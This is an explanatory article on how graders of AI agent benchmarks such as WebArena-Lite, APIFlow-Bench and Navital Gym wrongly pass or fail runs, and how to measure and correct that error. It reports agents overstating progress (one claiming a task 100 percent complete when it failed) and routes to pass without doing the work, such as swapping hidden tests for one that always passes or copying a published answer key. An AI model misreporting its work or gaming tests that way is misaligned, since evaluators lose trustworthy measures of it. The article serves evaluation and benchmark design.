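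### What people found in the rejected runs

*Auditing Web Agent Evaluation on WebArena-Lite* (Gan, He and colleagues, October 2026) partly measured how often the original graders are wrong about a current agent, which none of these changes shows. The researchers ran GPT-5.5 on all 165 tasks in WebArena-Lite, a selection from WebArena, in four settings, with a limit of 15 or 25 actions and with or without a guide to useful routes through the site. They graded the runs with the original WebArena evaluator, and people then reviewed every run it marked as failed.

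The reviewers overturned a verdict only when the evidence showed that the agent had met the request. They relied first on the state of the website, then on screenshots, the results of the agent's actions and its final answer. The agent's own notes came last and couldn't override the other evidence. This precaution was sensible because, in the setting with the most successes, the agent claimed the task was 100 percent complete in seven of the 102 runs that still counted as failures.

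| Setting | Passed by the grader | Passed after review | Added |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 actions | 49 (29.7%) | 58 (35.2%) | 9 |
| 15 actions, with guide | 49 (29.7%) | 61 (37.0%) | 12 |
| 25 actions | 43 (26.1%) | 57 (34.5%) | 14 |
| 25 actions, with guide | 51 (30.9%) | 63 (38.2%) | 12 |

The reviewers disagreed with 47 of the grader's 468 fails, or 10 percent. Those 47 runs make up 7.1 percent of all 660 runs and about a fifth of the runs the reviewers considered successful. Typical causes were a correct answer in the wrong format, a change to the site that the final check missed, and a valid result followed by an incompatible final action.

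The errors also distorted comparisons between settings. In the original scores, the agent without a guide completed six fewer tasks when the limit was raised from 15 to 25 actions. After the review, the difference was one task. At 15 actions, the guide made no difference to the original score but added three tasks to the corrected one. These differences are small and come from a single run per task, and even the corrected gains from the guide, of three and six tasks, aren't statistically significant.

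The reviewers left genuine failures in place. In one task, the user wanted a sales report for February. The agent entered the right dates but never ran the report, and the reviewers kept the failing grade even though the agent claimed substantial progress in its notes.

The review has gaps that limit how far the corrected scores can be trusted. A second person looked at ambiguous cases, but Gan and colleagues don't report how often the reviewers agreed. Gan and colleagues also suspect that at least one task began with changes left over from the previous run, which can make the grader fail a correct action or pass an agent that didn't do the work.

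More importantly, the reviewers looked only at failed runs, so their corrections could only raise the scores. The graders had passed 192 runs, and some of those passes may have been false, like the one in ServiceNow's example. If 10 percent were false, about 19 successes would disappear and the net correction would shrink from 47 runs to 28. Reviewing a random sample of the passed runs under the same rules would show whether the correction should be lowered.

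## APIFlow-Bench: testing the grader before testing agents

Gan and colleagues found WebArena's wrong verdicts by reviewing runs that the grader had already marked. A benchmark's designers can find some faults earlier by giving the grader runs whose correct verdict they already know. *APIFlow-Bench* (Wan, Nourian and colleagues, 2026) requires such tests before a task can be included.

APIFlow-Bench is a set of 467 tasks from Postman, which makes software for working with APIs. A language model generated 13 "worlds", each a simulated web API with its own records and a sequence of up to 20 subtasks. Of the 467 tasks, 241 are single subtasks and 226 are chains, in which the agent starts at the beginning of a world's sequence and works towards a goal further along. The instruction for a chain states one shortened goal and doesn't list the subtasks. The grader checks the last subtask and any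 earlier subtask that a later one depends on, so an agent can skip the rest. The median successful run on a 20-subtask chain makes only 14 tool calls.

### Tracing an answer to its source

Wan, in *APIFlow-Bench*, the July 2026 blog post that announced the benchmark, gives the full request for one task. A nightly job that collects readings from station stn-12 has stopped working because its access token expired. The error message names the address that issues new tokens. The user wants the live reading and its reference number. A correct run has four steps:

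1. The agent sends a POST to `/v3/oauth/token` and receives a new token.
2. It sends `GET /v3/stations/stn-12/readings` with that token.
3. The server returns the value 63.5 and the reference "telem-9f3a-2201".
4. The agent finishes with an answer card, a short JSON record of its answer.

```json
{"reading": 63.5, "ref": "telem-9f3a-2201"}
```

The run must pass two separate checks. The first looks for a distinctive value, here the reading, in the agent's workspace at the end of the run and traces it to the response that supplied it. The simulated server returns this exact reading only for requests to the current address with the new token. An older address returns different readings, and a summary page returns a rounded one.

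The second check compares the answer card with the reference, field by field. It ignores differences in number format, such as 48,210 versus 48210, but every field must be present.

| What the agent does | Source check | Answer card |
|---|---|---|
| Gets a new token, fetches the reading and returns both fields | Pass | Pass |
| Does the same work but only writes "The live reading is about 63.5" | Pass | Fail |
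| Copies the correct card from a published answer key and makes no calls | Fail | Pass |
| Reports a reading from the older address | Fail | Fail |

Several other designs lack a source check. MedAgentBench's grader, for example, accepted the runs from which Ghafouri had removed the laboratory lookup.

It also let Wan and colleagues publish the answer keys and 44,362 full transcripts, because an agent can't pass just by repeating a published answer. A model trained on the transcripts could still learn the correct calls. The protection is weaker for 28 of the single tasks, which have no specific state requirements and rely on the answer card and some structural checks.

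### Three tests of each grader

Before any agent attempted a subtask, Wan and colleagues tested its grader on three runs, without using a language model:

1. **An empty run must fail.** This reveals checks that pass without any evidence.
2. **The reference solution must pass.** This reveals a grader that rejects the intended answer.
3. **A run with corrupted evidence must fail.** The test damages the evidence for each check in turn, for instance by changing 63.5 to another number. This reveals checks that accept anything.

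The third test matters because a grader can pass the first two while checking almost nothing. A grader that checked only whether the agent had saved some value would fail the empty run and pass the reference solution.

But corrupting the evidence for existing checks can't reveal a missing check. Suppose the token task's grader didn't compare the reference number. It would still fail a run with a corrupted reading, so it would pass all three tests, but agents could then pass the task with any reference number.

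Leaving a step out of a reference solution can expose a missing check in the grader. Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Veritas*, created near-misses from the reference solutions for 146 airline and banking tasks in τ²-bench by removing one step or slightly changing one argument. On 33 tasks, the official grader rejected an empty run but accepted at least one near-miss. It rejected an average of only 53 percent of the near-misses for those 33 tasks.

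*GameLogicBench* (Che, Ge and colleagues, 2026) used a similar test for graders of game-programming tasks. Each grader had to reject versions of the game code that lacked one required capability. Graders built without this test accepted some incorrect submissions by agents.

Unrequested changes need another kind of test. In WorkArena, a set of browser tasks on business software, Abrich completed forms correctly but also filled in a field that the task didn't mention. The grader, which ran once after submission, passed all 36 of these runs, but it didn't pass any run with a planted omission or wrong value.

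The second test also shows little about whether the grader accepts other correct solutions, because a grader that accepts only the reference solution will pass. *VerifierBench* (2026), which tests how well language models write graders, therefore includes valid variants of each solution. In one example, a generated grader counted a permitted lookup of a customer's dispute history as an unrelated change and rejected all nine correct runs.

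### Solving subtasks and replaying chains

Next, a language model attempted each subtask ten times in the harness that would later score the agents. Wan and colleagues kept the subtask if at least three attempts passed. Otherwise, another model tried to repair it for up to three rounds. If the repairs failed, the generator could propose one replacement. If that also failed, the chain ended at the last subtask they had kept. Two of the 13 worlds stop early for this reason, after five and 14 subtasks.

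This test catches impossible tasks and requirements an agent can't discover. But it relies on the grader's verdicts, so an attempt that passes by taking a shortcut counts as a success. It also misses many false fails. If a grader rejected half of all correct runs at random, a model that always did the work correctly would still pass at least three of ten attempts about 95 percent of the time.

Wan and colleagues describe the model that made these attempts as less capable than the one that generated the tasks, but Wan's blog post names Claude Opus 4.8 for both jobs. If the blog post is right, the test shows only that a leading model could solve the subtasks. In either case, models from one family wrote, repaired and tried out the tasks, and models from that family are also ranked. Wan and colleagues acknowledge that this could give the family an advantage, although GPT-5.5, from another company,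 came first on the longest chains.

The ten attempts cover only subtasks, so Wan and colleagues tested the assembled chains by replaying the reference solutions. They required the full sequence to pass, which reveals any subtasks that stop working when combined. Where a later subtask depends on an earlier one, they also ran the last subtask's solution alone from the world's initial state. That run had to fail, because otherwise an agent could pass the chain by skipping straight to the last subtask.

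Of the 467 tasks, 465 passed their replays. But a replay follows the reference calls without using the instruction, so it can't detect when the instruction omits a step the agent has to take.

### Six errors that the tests missed

An independent reviewer then tried to break the finished grader by looking for correct solutions that it rejected and wrong answers that it accepted, and six of these attacks succeeded.

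Two of them revealed false fails, in which the grader required something that a correct run needn't contain. One check required the status code 200, although the server returned 201 for a successful creation. Another required the unit "USD", although the agent had no source for it. Wan and colleagues changed the first check to accept either code and the second to compare only the number.

The other four revealed false passes, in which an agent could get the distinctive value without doing the work that it was supposed to prove. The agent could:

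- copy the value from data it already had,
- find a total on a summary page instead of going through every page of results,
- guess a single web address and skip the chain, or
- read a result before the publishing step that should have produced it.

After the repairs, an agent could get the value only by doing the required work. For each of the six errors, Wan and colleagues then reran the attack and a correct solution, requiring the attack to fail and the solution to pass.

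The earlier tests were poorly suited to finding these errors. A reference solution can include a unit that its author knows but no agent could find. *Good Benchmarks* (Bercovich, 2026), a guide based on work on the command-line benchmark Terminal-Bench, recommends that a reference solution include the steps an agent would take to investigate the problem and use only the information available to the agent. A solution written that way would have left out "USD" and exposed the fault. The false passes are harder to find because a shortcut leaves the same value in the workspace as honest work, and corrupting that value doesn't reveal other ways an agent could have obtained it.

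Wan and colleagues describe all six as implementation errors rather than design flaws. That seems fair, but it means the source check is only as reliable as the simulated server behind each task. One reviewer made a single pass, and nobody recorded how much of the grader the attacks covered, so there may be more errors of the same kinds.

Zhang and colleagues searched more systematically for grader faults in another benchmark, Agents' Last Exam. A language model read the code of 82 graders and reported 723 suspected faults. After automatic checks and a second model's attempts to refute them, 158 remained. They ran counterexamples for 70 of these and confirmed 36, which affected 27 of the 82 tasks. Most of the other 34 were inconclusive because the reference solution itself didn't get full marks in their setup.

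### Eighteen chains that no model passed

Wan and colleagues ran 19 models five times on each of the 226 chains. All 1,710 runs on 18 of those chains failed, although a reference solution passes all 18. Seventeen of the 18 come from two worlds.

The graders for these chains check intermediate steps that the shortened instruction omits. Wan and colleagues leave open whether the omission caused the failures or the chains are too hard for current models.

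The omission seems the more likely cause. According to Anthropic, a pass rate of zero over many attempts usually means the task is broken, and the task description should make clear everything the grader checks. Wan and colleagues acknowledge that these chains don't meet that standard. However, the graders in these two worlds also check intermediate steps most strictly, so even clearly worded chains there might have low scores. Another chain with the same kind of omission had one pass in 95 runs, which suggests that an agent can occasionally take the unstated steps anyway.

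The zeros are also weaker evidence than 1,710 independent runs would be, because a model's five attempts at a chain tend to have the same result. Even when all 19 models fail a chain, the result is statistically compatible with a similar model having up to a 14.6 percent chance of passing it at least once in five attempts. Counting models with related training as one leaves about seven independent groups and raises that limit to 34.8 percent.

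Lue Chee Lip, Moraski and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes a Terminal-Bench Task Hard?*, screened 125 tasks that no agent had passed honestly:

| Finding | Tasks |
|---|---|
| The reference solution failed | 14 |
| Infrastructure faults caused at least half of the failures | 8 |
| Agents could pass only by bypassing the grader | 4 |
| Too little evidence that the task could be solved | 21 |
| Candidates for genuine difficulty | 78 |

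Lue Chee Lip and colleagues warn that a passing reference solution shows only that the grader accepts one route. The 18 APIFlow-Bench chains illustrate this. Their instructions are incomplete, but on the published evidence they would probably still join the 78 candidates.

Bercovich suggests settling disputes like this by adding the missing information to the instruction and running the task again. If the models then pass easily, the original chain mainly tested whether they could guess an unstated step.

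Wan and colleagues kept the 18 chains in the benchmark so that others could reproduce the results, and they report scores with and without them. Two of the 18 are among the benchmark's 11 chains of 20 subtasks. The models average 60.9 percent on all 11 and 74.4 percent when those two are excluded.

### Correct work with a rejected answer card

The nine unflagged 20-subtask chains produced 219 failures in 855 runs. In 169 of those failures (77 percent), the end state was correct and only the answer card failed. Wan and colleagues conclude that agents often do the work but then lose track of it when they deliver the result.

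But 167 of the 169 cases come from two worlds, where the pass rates are 4.2 and 17.9 percent. On the other seven chains, the models failed only 50 of 665 runs, a pass rate of 92.5 percent, close to their 92.9 percent on single subtasks. Almost all of the drop to 74.4 percent therefore comes from two worlds, and these results don't show that long chains are harder in general.

The 169 failures could reflect the agents' mistakes or the grader's strictness, depending on what was wrong with the cards. Wan and colleagues mention wrong values, missing fields and runs with no card, but don't say how common each was. An agent that reports the wrong number has failed the user. So has the agent that wrote only "The live reading is about 63.5", because the user also asked for the reference number. If it had given both numbers in a sentence, that would have been a full answer for a person but not for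 a program expecting JSON.

Bercovich argues that failing an agent for a dollar sign or a wrong top-level key measures format compliance, which isn't what a frontier benchmark is meant to test. APIFlow-Bench's comparison ignores the dollar sign but still requires the right structure.

The concentration in two worlds suggests a problem with those tasks, since the same models almost always fill in the card correctly elsewhere. An ambiguous field or two plausible values could have misled most of the models. The agents might still be at fault, since 21 runs on these two chains passed.

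A language model also judged 935 earlier runs on the 20-subtask chains, but its verdicts didn't affect the scores. It disagreed with the fixed rules on 202 runs, and in 198 of those the rules failed a run that the model considered defensible. The rules may be too strict, or the model may have been too generous. Advani found that confident closing messages mislead such judges, and Wan doesn't treat the comparison as evidence about the grader's validity. A better test would be to check the public transcripts to see whether most of the 167 rejected cards contain the same "wrong" value. If they do, the instruction or the reference answer may be at fault.

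### Recording when an agent stops

Two of the agent's seven tools let it stop without an answer, either to ask for clarification or to report that it is blocked. The ranking counts such a run as a failure, but the benchmark also records it as an abstention. Wan and colleagues argue that a benchmark rewards guessing if it can't distinguish a justified stop from an invented answer. Recording abstentions lets readers see the difference, but the ranking still favours guessing over abstaining because a guess may pass.

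For the same reason, APIFlow-Bench tries to exclude hidden requirements from its tasks. An agent that correctly stopped at one would still fail, while a reckless agent might pass by luck.

Agents rarely abstained, doing so in only seven of the 219 failures on the nine chains. On the 18 chains that no model passed, they abstained in eight of 1,710 runs, and one small model accounted for six of those. If those instructions do omit necessary steps, asking for clarification would have been sensible, although the agents may have had no sign that anything was missing.

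Postman's *APIFlow-Bench 1.0 Leaderboard* has separate columns for abstentions and refusals, which help explain some very low scores. On the 20-subtask chains, MiniMax-M3 passed four of 55 runs. It averaged 210 tool calls per run and abstained in 31 runs. Claude Fable 5 passed nine of 55, but a safety filter stopped 42 runs before any work began, leaving 13 that it could have passed.

### Navital Gym: reference agents and careless ones

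In some tasks, refusing is the correct result. *Navital Gym* (Bathla, 2026) presents 321 tasks on Indian payments, taxes, forms, travel and customer support, graded by fixed rules. Many have no valid answer, including 17 of the 55 trip-planning tasks. To pass one of these, the agent must refuse and give the right reason. τ-bench passes an agent that stays silent when it should refuse, but that agent would fail here because it gives no reason.

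Bathla tests the graders with scripted agents. Each environment has a reference agent that should pass every task. Agents that read nothing should pass no more than 25 percent of tasks. One returns an empty answer, one always refuses, and one always gives the most common answer. On the 50 payment tasks, the first two passed none and the third passed two.

Another scripted agent reads everything but makes two slips, and it still passes 80 percent of the public tasks on GST, India's goods and services tax. The grader may be scoring all of these tasks correctly, because the slips don't affect the result in every task. But the tasks are a poor test of care if a careless agent can pass most of them. Claude Haiku 4.5 passed 42 of the 50 GST tasks, only two more than the careless agent. Bathla reports that the 25 percent limit holds only on private task sets.

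Navital Gym's first releases also contained errors in the graders and tasks. After Bathla corrected them, Claude Opus 5.5's total rose from 264 to 315 of the 321 tasks.

At least one error remained in the corrected version. The payment instructions don't say that all fields in the answer must be at the top level of the JSON record. Claude Haiku 4.5 often put some of them one level deeper, so the grader marked correct values as missing. A reference agent wouldn't reveal this fault if its author already knew the required layout.

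Bathla measured the effect by accepting one extra level and changing nothing else. Haiku's score on the payment tasks rose from 26 to 32 out of 50, and no other model's score changed. Regrading APIFlow-Bench's saved runs with a more tolerant answer card would similarly show how many of the 167 failures in its two difficult worlds come from the card's format.

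## How grader error changes scores, and how it is measured

Navital Gym's strict answer layout caused Claude Haiku 4.5 to fail six of 50 payment tasks but caused no failures for the other models. The effect of such errors on a score depends on the agent's true success rate *p*, the grader's false-pass rate *a* (the share of wrong runs it accepts) and its false-fail rate *b* (the share of correct runs it rejects).

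### From true success to the reported score

The observed success rate counts the correct runs that the grader accepts, plus the wrong runs that it accepts by mistake:

$$\text{observed} = p(1-b) + (1-p)a$$

Suppose an agent truly succeeds in 60 percent of its runs, and the grader has a false-pass rate of 5 percent and a false-fail rate of 20 percent. Out of 100 runs, the grader passes 48 of the 60 correct ones and two of the 40 wrong ones, so the observed success rate is 50 percent.

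Collecting the terms in *p* gives *a* + (1 − *a* − *b*)*p*. With these error rates, an agent that never succeeds scores 5 percent and one that always succeeds scores 80 percent. Each point of real improvement adds 0.75 points to the score, so a true gap of five points between two agents shrinks to 3.75. It takes about 1.8 times as many runs to distinguish the smaller gap from chance.

The two kinds of error cancel out when *p* equals *a*/(*a* + *b*), which is 20 percent here. The grader scores agents above that level too low and agents below it too high. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies the same arithmetic to language-model judges. The judge in its example accepts 30 percent of wrong answers and rejects 10 percent of correct ones, so it gives too high a score to every model whose true accuracy is below 75 percent.

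Anyone who knows both error rates can reverse the calculation:

$$p = \frac{\text{observed} - a}{1 - a - b}$$

In the example, dividing 0.45 by 0.75 recovers the true 60 percent. This correction is the Rogan–Gladen estimator, which *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) traces to a 1978 paper. Epidemiologists use it to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test.

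### When the correction fails

Estimates of *a* and *b* usually come from a small number of runs that people have checked by hand. If people checked $m_w$ wrong runs and $m_c$ correct ones, and the grader marked *n* runs in total, the variance of the corrected rate is roughly

$$\frac{\dfrac{o(1-o)}{n} + (1-p)^2\,\dfrac{a(1-a)}{m_w} + p^2\,\dfrac{b(1-b)}{m_c}}{(1-a-b)^2},$$

where *o* is the observed rate. Suppose the grader passes 250 of 500 runs, and a hand check of 40 wrong and 40 correct runs finds two false passes and eight false fails. If those error rates were exact, the 95 percent interval for the true success rate would be 54 to 66 percent. Lee and colleagues' method, which adds small-sample adjustments to this formula, gives 49 to 74 percent. Most of the uncertainty comes from *b*, so checking more correct runs would help more than grading more runs.

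The formula's estimate becomes less reliable as *a* + *b* approaches 1, because the denominator shrinks toward zero. When the sum reaches 1, correct and wrong runs pass equally often, so the score gives no information about the agent. The formula can also produce impossible values, such as a negative success rate when the observed rate is 3 percent and the false-pass rate is 5 percent.

*Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of model judges that look for faults in transaction agents' conversations, describes two more limits. In one batch the judge flagged nothing, and no correction can recover the number of faults from that result. The study also had a detection rate for patterns of fault, but the correction needed a rate for single turns, so its other corrected figures are only rough. A benchmark would have the same problem if it measured *b* on individual checks and applied it to whole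 runs.

### How errors can reverse a ranking

Using one correction for every agent assumes that the grader has the same error rates for all of them. That assumption fails when the errors are concentrated in certain tasks. In a hypothetical benchmark of 100 tasks, for example, the grader rejects every correct run on 20 faulty tasks and makes no mistakes on the other 80.

| | Agent X | Agent Y |
|---|---|---|
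| Correct on the 80 sound tasks | 75 | 60 |
| Correct on the 20 faulty tasks | 0 | 20 |
| True success rate | 75% | 80% |
| Observed rate | 75% | 60% |
| Corrected with a shared *b* | 86% | 69% |

Y is five points better than X but scores 15 points lower, because *b* is zero for X and 25 percent for Y. Pooling their 155 correct runs gives a shared *b* of 13 percent. Correcting both scores with this shared value widens X's false lead to 17 points.

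*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports a real case of this with two small models, Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5, on biology questions. Gemma was 4.8 points more accurate, but a model judge's raw verdicts put it 12.7 points behind. Correcting both models with shared error rates put it 33 points behind, with a 95 percent interval that excluded zero. The judge could barely tell Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones, with 1 − *a* − *b* at 0.09 for Gemma and 0.38 for Qwen. Correcting each model separately avoided the confidently wrong result, but the interval then ran from 64 points behind to 53 points ahead.

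Most fixed rules should separate right from wrong better than that judge did, so they would amplify the error less. Even so, Fiedler recommends estimating 1 − *a* − *b* for each model before using the same correction for several models, and weakening the claim if the values are low or differ.

The distribution of errors also affects pass^k. If an agent always succeeds but the grader rejects 20 percent of its runs, its pass@1 is 80 percent. Its pass^3 is 51 percent if the rejections are random, but 80 percent if the grader rejects every run on the same fifth of the tasks.

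### What the July 2026 audit counted

Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, audited 150 published runs that graders had marked as failures. The runs came from five benchmarks for agents that operate websites and desktop software. For the four web benchmarks, the researchers grouped the failed runs by benchmark and agent, shuffled each group, and took runs from the groups in turn until they had filled a quota. For OSWorld, which tests desktop software, they took 20 failed runs from each of three agents, spread across applications. This gave them 158 runs, eight of which they set aside to calibrate their labelling rules.

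Reviewers then labelled each run as a genuine failure, a false fail, a broken task or unclear.

| Benchmark | Failed runs checked | False fails | Broken tasks | False fail or broken | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebArena | 23 | 5 | 0 | 21.7% | 10–42% |
| AssistantBench | 23 | 0 | 5 | 21.7% | 10–42% |
| OSWorld | 57 | 8 | 2 | 17.5% | 10–29% |
| VisualWebArena | 23 | 3 | 0 | 13.0% | 5–32% |
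| WorkArena | 24 | 0 | 0 | 0.0% | 0–14% |
| All | 150 | 16 | 7 | 15.3% | 10–22% |

OSWorld's false fails alone come to 14.0 percent. One of its broken tasks asked for the battery percentage on a virtual machine that had no battery data. On AssistantBench, whose tasks use the live web, agents ran into search engines that did not work and tests meant to block bots. WebArena's faults were in the grader, which in one run failed an agent that had correctly listed five book recommendations from a forum.

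The intervals use the Wilson method, which works better for small samples than the usual "plus or minus" formula. If a share *f* of *n* checked runs is wrong, the limits are

$$\frac{f + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{f(1-f)}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}, \qquad z = 1.96.$$

For 5 of 23, this gives 9.7 to 41.9 percent. The data therefore can't show whether one in ten or four in ten of the runs that WebArena's grader fails should have passed. Estimating a share near 20 percent to within five points would take about 250 failed runs from WebArena alone.

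#### Why a share of failures is not the false-fail rate

All these percentages have recorded failures as their denominator, while *b* is a share of correct runs. The two can be far apart. The example grader always has a *b* of 20 percent and an *a* of 5 percent, but the share of its fails that are wrong depends on the agent:

| Agent's true success rate | False fails as a share of recorded failures |
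|---|---|
| 10% | 2% |
| 60% | 24% |
| 90% | 65% |

Nearly all of a weak agent's recorded failures are genuine, because it produces few correct runs that the grader could wrongly reject. These false fails make up most of the recorded failures when an agent is strong and rarely fails for real. WorkArena's clean result may therefore reflect either a good grader or weak agents that produced few correct runs.

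Converting the share into *b* requires the success rate. If WebArena's grader had passed 30 percent of these agents' runs, all of them correctly, then false fails would be 21.7 percent of the other 70 percent, or about 15 percent of all runs. Correct runs would total about 45 percent of all runs, and the grader would have failed 15 of those 45, so *b* would be about a third. Broken tasks don't count toward *b*, because no agent could have done them correctly.

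#### How certain the labels are

The intervals account for sampling error but not for reviewers' mistakes. Two language models labelled all 150 runs, then two groups of people reviewed 104 of them, including every run the models disagreed on. On those 104, the share labelled as a false fail or broken task ranged from 7.7 percent for Claude Sonnet to 20.2 percent for one of the human groups. The 104 were chosen to be hard, so reviewers should disagree less on a typical run.

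Without screenshots, GPT-5.5 found only eight false fails instead of 14, and Claude found six instead of ten. An audit that uses only text logs could therefore miss about 40% of the false fails it would find with screenshots.

#### Auditing passes as well

Like Gan and colleagues' review of WebArena-Lite, the audit by Dong and colleagues covered only failed runs. Checking random samples of both passed and failed runs would also give the true success rate without a separate estimate of *a* and *b*. If a share *g* of the passes and a share *f* of the fails are wrong,

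$$p = o(1-g) + (1-o)f.$$

In the running example, the grader passes 250 of 500 runs. An auditor checks 100 of the passes and 100 of the fails, and finds four false passes and 24 false fails. The estimated true pass rate is 0.5 × 0.96 + 0.5 × 0.24, or 60 percent, accurate to within about four points for this set of runs. Auditing each agent separately also avoids the shared-correction problem.

### The Agentic Benchmark Checklist

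An audit measures errors after the runs are finished. The Agentic Benchmark Checklist, by Zhu and colleagues, lists places to look for them beforehand. They drew it up from 17 widely used benchmarks, earlier reports of faults and their own experience, and divided it into three parts:

- **Task validity** asks whether an agent can complete the task if, and only if, it has the ability being tested. The items include clearing old data between tasks, keeping answers out of the agent's reach, freezing the environment and supplying a program that solves the task.
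- **Outcome validity** asks whether a pass really means success. The items depend on the grading method. A text search should handle negation and resist an agent that lists every possible answer, while a check of the end state should allow every acceptable result and look for unwanted changes.
- **Reporting** asks whether the benchmark publishes its data and code, estimates the effect of known flaws, gives statistical uncertainty and compares agents with suitable baselines.

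Zhu and colleagues applied the checklist to ten benchmarks. Seven had flaws in task validity, seven in outcome validity, and all ten had gaps in reporting. Eight came with no acknowledgment of weaknesses in their design or code.

The sizes of the resulting errors aren't directly comparable. In SWE-Lancer, a set of programming jobs, an agent could replace the hidden tests with one that always passes and score 100 percent without doing any work. That score is the most a cheating agent could gain, and the share of τ-bench tasks that a silent agent passes is a maximum of the same kind. In OSWorld, the error was measured on an actual agent, whose score in the Chrome section fell by 28 percentage points because changes to live websites had broken 13 of the 46 tasks. For KernelBench, which tests code for graphics chips, a closer check of existing solutions showed that the benchmark had overstated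 the share of correct ones by 31 percentage points.

The checklist's main success is CVE-Bench, in which agents attack websites with known security holes. In one kind of attack, the agent makes a database pause and infers its contents from the delay. The grader only searched the database log for the SLEEP command, so an agent could pass by putting the word anywhere in a query, even if the command never ran. This fault inflated scores by 32.5 percentage points. Zhu and colleagues report that the checklist reduced overestimation by 33 points, which seems to be the effect of fixing this one fault, rounded up.

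They found another fault because agents passed one type of attack suspiciously often. Agents were supposed to make the website contact a forbidden server, but they could pass by contacting the server themselves. Fixing this lowered success rates by 10 percent.

The same team wrote the checklist and ran this test of it, so the test doesn't show how many faults another team would find. The checklist gives every item one point, although a single fault can matter more than all the others. SWE-Lancer's exposed tests would invalidate its scores even if it satisfied every other item. The item count is best used to decide where to look for grader error, which an audit can then measure.

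### When the reference answer is wrong

A grader can correctly compare an agent's answer with the reference answer and still give the wrong verdict if the reference is wrong. An agent that finds the right answer then fails, and one that repeats the reference's mistake passes, so a single wrong reference answer raises both *a* and *b*.

*Scalably Enhancing the Clinical Validity of a Task Benchmark with Physician Oversight* (Ye, Tawfik and colleagues, 2025) examines this problem in MedCalc-Bench, where a model reads a patient's notes and calculates a medical score, such as the risk of a stroke. The benchmark's designers used GPT-4 to extract the facts from each note and 55 programs to calculate the reference scores from them. The grader accepts numerical answers within 5 percent of the reference score.

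The auditors gave each of the 1,047 test answers to Gemini 2.5 Pro, which could search the web, and asked five times whether the answer was wrong. They flagged the 279 answers (26.6 percent) for which at least four of the five replies were yes. A physician picked seven flagged cases in his specialty and agreed with the criticism in all seven. That is encouraging, but by the Wilson method, seven out of seven is compatible with the model's criticisms being right only 65 percent of the time.

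The faults came from several stages. GPT-4 seems to have read a haemoglobin value as albumin, a different blood protein. A program for a coma scale added one item twice. One question applied a correction for high blood sugar to a patient whose blood sugar was low, and another used a formula meant for people to work out fluids for a cat. Some notes covered weeks of treatment with no indication of which day the score was for, so several answers were defensible.

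In a second stage, Gemini recalculated the answers without seeing the originals. At least four of its five attempts agreed for 887 test cases. The new answer differed from the original by more than 5 percent in 220 of these, and in another 66 Gemini concluded that the score couldn't be calculated. Three physicians then worked out 50 cases themselves without seeing either answer. They agreed with the original in 10 and with the new one in 37. The auditors had chosen these cases from those with the largest disagreements, so well over 20 percent of all the original answers are correct. But the physicians also disagreed with 13 of the 50 new answers, so the corrected set still contains errors.

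#### Training on corrected answers

Ye, Tawfik and colleagues tested whether the errors matter in training by training two copies of Qwen3-8B on the same 4,593 examples in the same order. They rewarded one copy for matching the original answers and the other for matching the corrected ones. Graded against corrected answers on the 887 test cases, the first copy scored 62.6 percent and the second 71.4 percent, a gap of 8.7 points before rounding. The gap persisted across nine combinations of training settings.

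This shows that training doesn't simply average out the bad answers. It is weaker evidence that the second model is better at medicine, because the same Gemini procedure produced both its training answers and the test answers. If Gemini consistently favours one reading of an ambiguous note, the second model could learn to favour it too and get credit for doing so. Grading both models on cases that physicians had worked out would separate this effect from real improvement in medicine.

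### Do errors multiply?

Caban (2026), in *Measurement Without Validity*, tries to combine the errors from different stages of a benchmark into one number. The model gives a score between 0 and 1 to the validity of the tasks ($V_1$), the realism of the simulated users ($V_2$) and the reliability of the judging ($V_3$), and sets

$$V_\text{total} \le V_1 \times V_2 \times V_3.$$

An early version of the paper used illustrative values of 0.70, 0.80 and 0.65, which give 0.36. The later version doesn't calculate a total for any benchmark, and it describes the formula as a conceptual model, not a proved theorem.

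That caution is justified because several inputs don't measure what they are used to represent. For τ-bench's retail tasks, $V_1$ is 0.62, which is 1 minus the 38 percent of *airline* tasks that a do-nothing agent passes. That agent passes 6 percent of retail tasks, which would give 0.94. For OSWorld, Caban applies the 28-point error from the Chrome section to the whole benchmark.

For SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming tasks, $V_1$ is calculated from the share of leaderboard entries that changed when researchers added better tests. Caban gives this share as 41 percent, but Zhu and colleagues, citing a similar finding, put it at 24 percent. Neither figure is the share of bad tasks, since a small fault can reorder many closely ranked agents. Zhu and colleagues also report that agents could pass 5.2 percent of the tasks without a correct solution, which would make $V_1$ about 0.95 instead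 of 0.59.

Multiplication can underestimate how many tasks are sound. Suppose 20 of 100 tasks have faulty instructions and 20 have faulty grading. The formula predicts that 64 are sound, which is about right if the faults are independent, but if they affect the same 20 tasks, 80 are sound, which is above the supposed upper limit. Correlated failures therefore raise the share of sound tasks, although the early version says they lower the total. The product also can't correct a score, because it doesn't distinguish false passes, which raise the score, from false fails, which lower it.

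Researchers often judge reliability by how well several raters agree, but a rule-based grader always gives the same verdict on the same work, even when that verdict is wrong. In the later version, Caban therefore concludes that $V_3$ is undefined for such graders and that someone has to compare their verdicts with human ones.
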